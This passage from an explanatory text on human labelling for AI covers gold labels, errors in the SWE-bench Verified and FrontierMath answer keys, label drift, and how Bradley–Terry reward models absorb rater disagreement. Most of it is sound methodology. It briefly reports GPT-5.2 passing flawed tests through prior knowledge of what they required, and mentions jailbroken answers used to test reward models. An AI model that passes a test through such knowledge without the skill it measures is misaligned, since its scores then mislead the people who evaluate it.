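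In practice, experts often disagree more than this. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 benchmark questions on which an automatic grader had rejected a model's answer. They judged whether the question or its reference solution, the grader, or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and gave the same verdict on 71.4%, and a third review settled the other 56. In 34 of those 56, neither student blamed the model, and they differed only on whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model had made an error.

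The students chose their areas of expertise and could skip up to 15 questions outside them, which probably prevented some guesses. But they saw an AI system's preliminary review, so two matching verdicts aren't fully independent. The remaining 54 questions had only one reviewer.

Experts can also try to resolve their disagreements through discussion. For *ErrorRadar* (2024), a test of whether models can find mistakes in worked mathematics problems, three education specialists located and classified each mistake separately, then explained their reasoning to one another where they differed and tried to reach a consensus. This works well in mathematics, where a good argument can show that one of them is wrong. On matters of judgment, discussion may only make them conform, as Jafari and colleagues warned.

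A developer can also have the people who wrote the guideline write the gold labels, as OpenAI's researchers did for InstructGPT and Google's specialists did for DICES, although such labels can't reveal errors in the policy itself. Crowdworkers can produce gold labels too. In the TikTok study, three or six crowdworkers voted on each of the 1,200 gold comments, while only one labeled each of the 3,800 comments used to train the classifiers. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, because a wrong gold label distorts the score of every classifier in the study.

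### What gold labels are used for

Developers often hide gold items among ordinary ones to check whether raters are paying attention. For *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments* (2019), MTurk workers marked the part of a code comment that summarises what the code does. One of the 21 comments on each page came from a gold set that professionals had annotated.

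At that rate, a worker must label 420 comments to complete 20 gold items, and 20 is still a small sample. If the developer drops everyone who gets fewer than 15 right, a worker whose true accuracy is 80% has about a one in five chance of losing the job.

These checks affect workers' income. MTurk lets clients pay bonuses, refuse payment and restrict a task to workers with a good record. For *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), a set of 5,000 labelled medical abstracts, researchers admitted only workers whose clients had approved at least 90% of their earlier jobs. They then blocked those who were clearly ignoring the instructions and offered the best ones higher pay to continue. They started with the least technical labels and moved to harder ones once they had found capable workers. When clients require a minimum approval rate, a worker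 who loses payment because of a faulty gold label may also lose access to other clients' jobs.

Snow and colleagues found an incorrect gold label when they asked lay workers to choose the meaning of "president" in each of 177 sentences: the head of a company, of the United States, or of another country. The majority vote differed from the gold label on only one sentence, which began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The gold label was "head of a company", and the workers voted nine to one against it. If this sentence had been a hidden test item, the nine workers who answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

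Errors in gold labels can also make raters look less accurate than they are. If a rater and the gold label are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 82% of items. Developers also reuse gold items to detect changes in labelling over time. When raters are supposed to represent the public, Coyne would not score their opinions against gold labels.

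### Errors in expert answer keys

Two prominent benchmarks show how many errors can survive expert review. Both test ability against an answer key, so their gold labels mark whether a solution is correct rather than which of two answers people prefer.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and automated tests check whether the model's fix works. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark for unfair tests and vague descriptions. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently. The final set contains 500 of these problems.

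In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of those 500. The company had picked the problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

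- In 49, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail.
- In 26, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, while its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
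- Seven had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions cause such failures. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Those problems could also have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would tend to miss.

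Even flaws in 16.4% of the problems are enough to distort the top scores. If no model could pass the flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models did pass them, but not necessarily through skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. Flawed tests can therefore favour models that already know what the tests require, much as DICES's gold labels favour raters who know Google's policy.

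The second benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. Its publisher is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems:

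| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this figure is a share of the whole benchmark, so it measures how often the original problems were faulty. It may be too low if the reviewers missed errors. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the errors, since they were about as common in the lower tiers as in the hardest one.

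Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". If each error made the recorded answer wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 58%. After the corrections, all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar. We would expect this if a wrong recorded answer mostly lowers the scores of whichever models find the right one. The old benchmark was therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

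Neither error rate applies to preference or safety labels. The mathematics problems take specialists hours or days to solve, and the software tests have to accept every valid fix, including ones no reviewer thought of. Choosing the safer of two chatbot answers is usually easier. But errors in the mathematics and software benchmarks are easier to prove, since a mathematician can check a calculation and an engineer can run a correct fix that the tests reject. If a specialist gives the wrong gold label to the advice about the woman's sleeping pills, nobody can run a test to prove the error.

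The developer can still look for signs that a gold label may be wrong. The nine votes about the Egyptian president and o3's repeated failures were both reasons to recheck the key for those items. A developer that keeps individual votes can list the gold items that its most reliable raters most often get "wrong" and send them to an expert who hasn't seen the original label.

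## How labels drift over time

An expert who rechecks an old gold label may disagree with it even though nobody made a mistake, because the standard has moved in the meantime. Label drift is a change over time in the label that the same content would receive. Developers tend to notice it indirectly. Suppose raters marked 30% of a chatbot's answers unsafe in January and only 15% in June. The chatbot may have become safer, but other changes could contribute to the same fall. Take answer A, which left the woman to decide about her second sleeping pill:

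| Cause | What happens to answer A | Error or intended? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater is inconsistent | She marks it unsafe on Monday and safe on Friday | Error, unless she had a reason to change her mind |
| The pool's standard shifts | After months of seeing worse answers, most raters stop flagging it | Usually an error, since nobody decided on it, but raters may also have learned to apply the guideline better |
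| The guideline changes | A new version allows information about doses | Intended |
| The model improves | A newer model asks about the allergy tablet first | Intended |
| Somebody or something else does the rating | A new vendor's staff label it, or a chatbot does | Intended if the developer chose it, an error if a rater secretly uses a chatbot |

Better answers from a newer model change the unsafe rate just as label drift does, though they aren't strictly label drift because the content is different. Intended changes to the guidelines also cause trouble if nobody records them, because a developer that combines labels from before and after a change trains its classifier on two definitions of "unsafe". Bentley and colleagues publish each version of Spring Health's rubric under its own tag, so a reader can check which definition a verdict was based on.

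### Asking the same rater twice

Showing a rater the same item again after a delay helps separate guesses from firmly held views. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends doing this alongside the usual checks of agreement between raters.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested lay people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list and drinks per day. Six of these choices appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a new order so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

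Participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who does so 20% of the time will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). OpenAI's labelers in 2022 agreed with one another more often than that, though on a very different task. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore probably comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

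Carelessness doesn't fully explain the changes. People changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult or weighed more facts, and slower participants changed theirs slightly more often than quick ones. Some participants also relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

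Raters seem more consistent on easier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their scores moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, equivalent to a fifth to a third of the scores changing by one point.

Experts also contradict themselves, sometimes systematically. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The second set of labels followed roughly the same sequence as the first, shifted by one step. The study covers only one reader, but it shows that counting mismatches can make an orderly shift look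 like guessing.

### Experts and lay raters over a month

Raters also change how they label as they learn from the work. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that "your understanding of the construct will change" as you label. Shankar and colleagues described the same problem in 2024 and called it criteria drift. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they partly discover those criteria by grading. The first and last labels in a project may therefore follow different standards even if nobody changes the guideline.

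In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) compared how experts' and lay raters' labelling changes over time. Ten experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and 15 non-experts (teachers, parents and adolescents) looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

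| | Experts | Non-experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with their own earlier labels (alpha) | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| Agreement with one another, first round | 0.383 | 0.290 |
| Agreement with one another, second round | 0.405 | 0.286 |
| Techniques marked per dialogue, first round | 2.06 | 2.68 |
| Techniques marked per dialogue, second round | 2.29 | 2.51 |

The experts contradicted themselves less, but they did not necessarily drift less. They marked more techniques the second time while the non-experts marked fewer, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.62 techniques per dialogue in the first week to 0.22 a month later. The number of possible consequences the experts listed also rose, from 2.28 per dialogue to 3.27, while the non-experts' figure hardly changed. Some of the apparent difference in expertise may therefore be a difference in how new raters approach an unfamiliar task,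 although Markiewicz and colleagues report significant changes only for the experts' written observations, not for the technique counts.

The total number of technique labels barely changed between rounds, from 1,821 to 1,816, but the 25 raters kept on average only 65% of the first-round labels for each technique. They kept "flattery" about three quarters of the time but "liking", a vaguer category, only 41% of the time. They often replaced "liking" with a more specific technique.

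Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence, partly because language models learned slightly more from the second-round labels. With 30 examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 using second-round labels and 0.521 using first-round labels, measured by overlap with labels from the middle of the project. But the same raters produced those middle labels, after a question session that followed the first round. The second-round labels may match them better because the raters had settled on a shared standard, which wasn't necessarily a better one. The raters also became more confident, but that isn't evidence of accuracy.

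The task also differs from judging a chatbot's advice, and a month is a short time. Markiewicz and colleagues report that Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, observed that raters agree with themselves less over time. So it's unclear whether psychiatrists or pharmacists would keep the experts' advantage over a year.

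### Ratings with no preference behind them

A rater may also contradict herself because she never had a view. Ghafouri and colleagues start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers on some issues. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, and sorted 44 contradictions from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale:

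| Kind of response | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but has to answer | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: she forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact: she misreads the answer or the task | An answer that merely repeats the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
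| Genuine preference, in this case not yet settled | An answer that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart:

- **Time.** The rater judges the same item on another occasion. If her answers differ widely, she may have no attitude.
- **Framing.** She judges the same request in different words. If the wording changes her score, she is probably constructing a preference.
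- **Order.** She sees the same two answers in reverse order. If she keeps choosing the one on the left, she may be saving effort.
- **Related items.** She judges different items that involve the same value, which shows whether she has a coherent position.

For the first three tests, a rater's score is the share of repeats on which she gives the same answer. On a 100-point scale, answers up to 15 points apart can count as the same. None of the tests detects a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because she applies that meaning consistently. The tests can identify some errors, but they can't distinguish a rater who defines a label differently from one who has different values.

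The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They assumed that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they counted every contradictory score for a greeting as a non-attitude. PRISM users also rated answers within conversations, so a person who scored the same reply differently may have been reacting to what came before it.

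Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and found a gap of 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). Another problem with this headline rate is that only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers, although nearly all had identical prompts. In the other 71, the person may have scored the answers differently because one was better.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers checked consistency using seven pairs of similar prompts. A person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%), but roughly two thirds of those came from pairs the researchers considered meaningfully different. The best evidence comes from three pairs they judged equivalent, where the two scores differed by more than 30 points in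 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

### Whether the filter removes noise or an opinion

To find inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of her scores drawn at random

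A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of her scores. The paper reports that 18.6% of verdicts flip when only the half of the pool with the lower ratios is kept. This filter would move the overall mean rating by about 6.6 points. The abstract says over 13, but 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves of the pool, and dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half that difference.

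The ratio also doesn't measure whether a rater contradicts herself, because the prompts within a theme differ. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about privacy 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 14 and 800. If randomly drawn scores have a variance of 1,000 for both raters, their ratios are 0.014 and 0.8. The filter would keep the first rater and probably drop the second, even if both would give the same scores again next month. The second may think that some questions about privacy are harmless.

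Raters with higher ratios were more lenient (the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. But the filter may also have removed people who see less harm or who make finer distinctions, which would change whose opinions are counted. The removed raters don't appear to be a demographic group, since age, education, politics and religion predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, but they may still share an opinion.

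Some of the verdicts probably flipped for reasons other than inconsistency. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers used only the low-ratio half, and 11 changed when they used only the high-ratio half. Any smaller or different pool will flip some close votes, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. To test the filter, researchers could give the lenient raters the same prompts again. Whether they repeat their scores would show if the filter is discarding a consistent view or mostly noise.

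### New raters, including chatbots

A single new rater can change a small pool's labels more than months of gradual drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave the same label to 62% of items. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the returning annotators. The three averaged about 40%, while the two returning annotators alone averaged 27%. A developer that tracked only the overall average could have concluded that stigma had become much more common. The newcomer wasn't necessarily wrong, and may have applied a broader but defensible definition.

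Replacing human raters with an LLM judge, or one LLM judge with another, also changes who rates. When Bentley and colleagues gave four language models the same conversations and rubric, agreement between pairs of models (alpha) ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. A developer that switches to a newer judge should therefore expect some verdicts to change even if the chatbot and the rubric stay the same.

Raters who secretly use a chatbot, as some of Mercor's contractors did, are harder to notice. The labels from each of Bentley and colleagues' models were almost perfectly consistent over five runs on the same conversations (an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98). A contractor who pastes every item into a chatbot could therefore pass a repeated-item consistency test that a conscientious psychiatrist fails. Contractors who use the same chatbot would also tend to agree with one another, and an update to the chatbot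 could shift all their labels at once.

### Anchor items

Developers can detect many of these changes with anchor items, which raters label again at intervals without knowing they are repeats. Unlike a gold item, an anchor doesn't need a correct label, because the developer compares new labels only with earlier ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 5%, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate individual consistency, but a rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats. Twenty repeats can therefore identify a rater who is guessing, but they are too few to rank the others.

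To measure a shift across the whole pool of raters, the developer combines every rater's anchors. Suppose the share of new answers rated unsafe falls from 30% in January to 15% in June, while the share of anchors rated unsafe falls from 30% to 24%. The anchors haven't changed, so their 6-point fall must come from the raters or their instructions. If the same shift applies to the new answers, the other 9 points of their 15-point fall come from safer content.

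That condition may not hold. The raters now flag four fifths of what they used to. If they also flag four fifths as many of the new answers, they would have marked 18.75% (15/0.8) of those answers unsafe under the January standard. The change in content then accounts for 11.25 points of the fall and the change in the raters for 3.75. The raters' shift could be larger on the new answers if most of them are borderline, because a small change in strictness affects borderline cases most. Adding some recent answers to the anchors each month would make the estimate more reliable.

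The developer also needs to rule out ordinary inconsistency. With one label for each of 200 anchors, the number of unsafe labels falls from 60 to 48. If 20 labels changed from unsafe to safe and eight changed the other way, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If 35 changed one way and 23 the other, the fall would be the same, but it would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep the individual labels as well as the rates.

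Anchors can also help separate the causes of drift. If returning raters label them as before and new raters don't, the change in staff is responsible. If the guideline has changed, the developer can test its effect by having some raters use the old version and others the new one. But some anchors should get a new label, for example when doctors discover that a drug is more dangerous than they thought.

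Bentley and colleagues checked for drift by calculating how well the clinicians agreed after every 30 conversations, and gave them general feedback each time. Agreement (alpha) was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. These figures are cumulative, so agreement in the later batches was probably around 0.75. The researchers consider the change too small to matter, but acknowledge that they don't know whether the clinicians would have drifted more without the feedback.

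But measuring agreement can't detect a drift that all the clinicians share. If they had become more lenient together, alpha might hardly have changed. Each batch also came from a different chatbot, so greater leniency in the last batch would have made that chatbot look safer than the others. The researchers could have checked for this by hiding a few conversations from the first batch in the second and third.

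## What the reward model learns from the labels

Careless votes, shared mistakes and shifts in strictness all affect the language model through the labels. Most reward models learn from these labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns paired comparisons into scores. The formula treats every label alike, but random errors and consistent differences between raters affect the scores very differently.

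### From votes to scores

A reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when the gap is 3. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the percentage, so a reward, like the preference labels behind it, doesn't show whether an answer is good in itself.

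Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty called the loss. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, give the standard version, which averages this quantity over all records:

loss = −log P(recorded winner preferred)

The loss is 0.13 when the reward gap is 2 in favour of the recorded winner, and 2.13 when it is 2 in favour of the loser. If a share p of raters prefers answer 1, the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is also p. The reward gap is then the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Most datasets contain each pair only once, but they contain many similar pairs, and training brings the gap close to the value that fits the votes across all of them.

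Suppose one answer warns the woman that her allergy tablet adds to the effect of the sleeping pills, and another assures her that two pills are fine. If 90% of pharmacists prefer the warning, the reward gap is log 9, or 2.20. Now suppose careless clicking reverses a random 20% of their labels. The warning is then preferred in 74% of the records (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap shrinks to 1.05, but the warning still gets the higher reward. Random flips move the share of votes closer to 50%, and they push it past 50% only if they affect more than half the labels.

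A consistent difference between pools can. Suppose 30% of the labels come from pharmacists, who prefer the warning 90% of the time, and 70% come from lay raters, who overlook the tablet and prefer the warning only 35% of the time. The warning wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.35, or 51.5%, of the records:

| Source of the labels | Votes for the warning | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacists | 90% | 2.20 |
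| Pharmacists, with 20% of labels flipped | 74% | 1.05 |
| Lay raters | 35% | −0.62 |
| 30% pharmacists, 70% lay raters | 51.5% | 0.06 |
| 20% pharmacists, 80% lay raters | 46% | −0.16 |

If pharmacists supply less than about 27% of the labels, the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same mix of annotators would only make the 51.5% estimate more precise.

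The size of the gap matters as well as its sign. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty from the reward when the language model departs from its original behaviour. In the simplest version, with a penalty weight of 1, ideal training multiplies the odds that the model gives the warning rather than the reassurance by e raised to the power of the gap. That factor is 9 with the pharmacists' labels, 2.8 after the random flips and 1.06 with the 30–70 mixture. With the mixture, the model hardly changes even though the developer has paid for pharmacists.

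These proportions are invented, but a developer could run a real test with MultiPref, which has two experts and two crowdworkers per item. They could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', then compare the models on answers independently checked for accuracy. Splitting the four raters into random pairs and training a model on each pair's labels would show how much difference to expect by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, but their main experiments pool the two groups' votes.

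### Differences the reward model has no access to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she followed. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model combines differences in hidden context by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. With unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the answer with the highest Borda count gets the highest reward.

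This answer isn't always the one that most raters prefer. The example could include a third answer, a flat refusal to discuss medicines. Suppose 60% of raters rank the reassurance first, the warning second and the refusal last, and the other 40% rank the warning first, the refusal second and the reassurance last.

| | Against the warning | Against the reassurance | Against the refusal | Borda count |
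| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | – | 40% | 100% | 0.7 |
| Reassurance | 60% | – | 60% | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0% | 40% | – | 0.2 |

The warning gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the reassurance to it. If the developer leaves the refusal out of the comparisons, the reassurance gets the highest reward instead. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore change which one is rewarded most, even if the only answer added is one that nobody ranks first.

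Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% falsely marked the refusal as better than the warning, the warning's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and the reassurance would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from the information and 20% gain ten. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against it, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many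 a developer collects.

If hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer, the rewards still rank the answers by average benefit. A rater's ordinary inconsistency is close to this kind of noise, but an error shared across the pool, such as overlooking the same drug interaction, is not.

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that answer 1 wins is:

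P(answer 1 preferred) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version is categorical and assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A large spread in an answer's scores suggests that a hidden factor is affecting the labels. The developer can then be cautious and judge the answer by the low end of its score range.

They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in one part and the more harmless answer in the other. The table shows how often each reward model scored a "jailbroken" answer, one in which a trick prompt had produced harmful content, above a safe one. It also shows how often the reward model picked the answer that raters had found more helpful on ordinary prompts:

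| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Matches helpfulness labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low end of the range | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model was worse than the standard one until the researchers used the low end of its predicted range. The improvement therefore comes from this cautious rule, which depends on the predicted spread. But the rule also lowers the score of any answer that divides raters, including a correct one that only the pharmacists recognise as correct.

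### How a safety classifier inherits a threshold

The helpful-only and harmless-only models show how much the question raters are asked can affect a trained model. Part of the difference between the two may come from the conversations, since workers provoked the model they were talking to only when collecting the harmlessness data. But the harmless-only model could hardly have learned to favor helpfulness from labels that didn't record it.

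A safety classifier similarly learns to predict the label its raters would give, and it usually blocks an answer when it estimates more than a 50% chance that the label would be "unsafe". Suppose answers vary in risk from 0 to 10, specialists mark everything above 4 as unsafe, and lay raters mark everything above 6 as unsafe. A classifier trained on the lay labels will block answers above about 6 and let through those between 4 and 6. If it is trained on equal numbers of labels from both groups, it will estimate about a 50% chance of "unsafe" for answers between 4 and 6, and small differences in wording may determine which ones it blocks.

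A test set labeled by the same pool of annotators as the training data can't reveal where their labels differ from experts' labels. On the DICES conversations, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the crowd's majority labels would score 100% on a test set with those labels, but only 66% on the safety specialists' gold labels.

The developer can correct for leniency by training on individual votes and blocking an answer when the predicted share of "unsafe" votes exceeds, for example, 30%. This works if lay raters and specialists rank answers by safety in the same order and differ only in how unsafe an answer must be before they reject it. It works badly if 40% of lay raters object to a coarse joke and only 5% notice a dangerous dose, because lowering the threshold to 30% blocks the joke but not the dose.

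### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues tested how random label errors affect reward models by reversing labels in four public preference datasets and training models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and the dataset. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would mean an accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing between two answers. These figures are less reassuring than the researchers' conclusion that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

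The tolerance that Shen and colleagues found arises because accuracy counts only whether the better answer gets the higher reward, and random flips shrink the gap between the two rewards without changing its sign. As they flipped more labels, the predicted chances moved towards 50%, as in the pharmacists' example. The predictions also became better calibrated, meaning that they matched the actual results more closely. For one dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model had been too confident.

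Random errors do more damage when the answers are close in quality. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves a 54–46 split, and a developer needs roughly six times as many labels to detect the preference as reliably. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this on the part of a benchmark that pairs good answers with great ones. Large reward models trained on three older human-labelled datasets scored no more than 60%, while the same kind of model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tests only on easy pairs could wrongly conclude that label quality hardly matters.

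All the label flips in the experiment by Shen and colleagues were random. A developer can learn from the results what to expect from tired raters, but very little about what to expect from a pool of raters who make the same mistake on every question about drug interactions.

### Whether to train on close calls

Many developers remove the pairs on which raters disagree. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators from Scale AI rated each pair from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3) in either direction. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar votes, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which these votes were still far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Removing the outlying votes and these pairs raised agreement (kappa) from 0.489 to 0.878.

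This method can also discard a lone expert's vote. Suppose a pharmacist rates the warning "much better" and three generalists rate the reassurance "slightly better". The generalists' votes are the three most similar, so the dataset records a slight preference for the reassurance. If there were only two generalists, the votes would be too far apart and the method would drop the pair from the dataset.

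In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for keeping only clear cases. Training on a single label treats the winner as certain, even if only 60% of raters would choose it. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take more than 90 labels per pair, which is far too expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues instead train a first reward model, keep the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and train a second model on those. They report that the second model predicts preferences better and produces better language models.

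The argument is weaker for single votes than for majority labels, because the derivation treats the recorded winner as the answer most raters prefer. When raters split 60–40, a single vote goes to the less popular answer four times in ten, though over many similar pairs these votes give the right average. The filter also removes pairs on which the pools' preferences cancel out. In the example with 30% pharmacists, the gap is only 0.06, so the method would discard the comparison as uninformative, although the pharmacists were nearly unanimous.

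Gooding and Mansoor found that a reward model was most accurate on new comparisons when it was trained on a mixture of clear and close cases. They trained models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 data on summaries: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst, which is unsurprising because the winner of an 11–11 vote is arbitrary.

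But the best model overall wasn't the best on every measure. Gooding and Mansoor compared the rewards with experts' ratings of other summaries. For relevance, the model trained on the mixture had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the experts, against 0.51 for the model trained on high-agreement pairs. For factual consistency with the source, the correlations were 0.35 for the mixture and 0.75 for high agreement. This may be because raters agree when a summary contains an obvious error, so a model trained on high-agreement pairs learns more about errors. The experiment was small and covered only one task, but it suggests that the right filter depends on what the developer wants the reward to measure.

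### Contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested what standard reward models do with pairs that divide raters. One of their models learned to predict the combined helpfulness score, from 1 to 5, that HelpSteer2's annotators gave an answer. The average difference between the two predicted scores was:

| How the raters judged the pair | Gap between predicted scores |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
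| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
| Disagreed | 1.22 |
| Disagreed sharply, with clear preferences both ways | 1.34 |

The gap for contested pairs in general is 1.22, about halfway between the gaps for a tie and for an agreed winner. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed ones. That description is more accurate for sharply contested pairs, where a confident reward does the most harm to the losing side.

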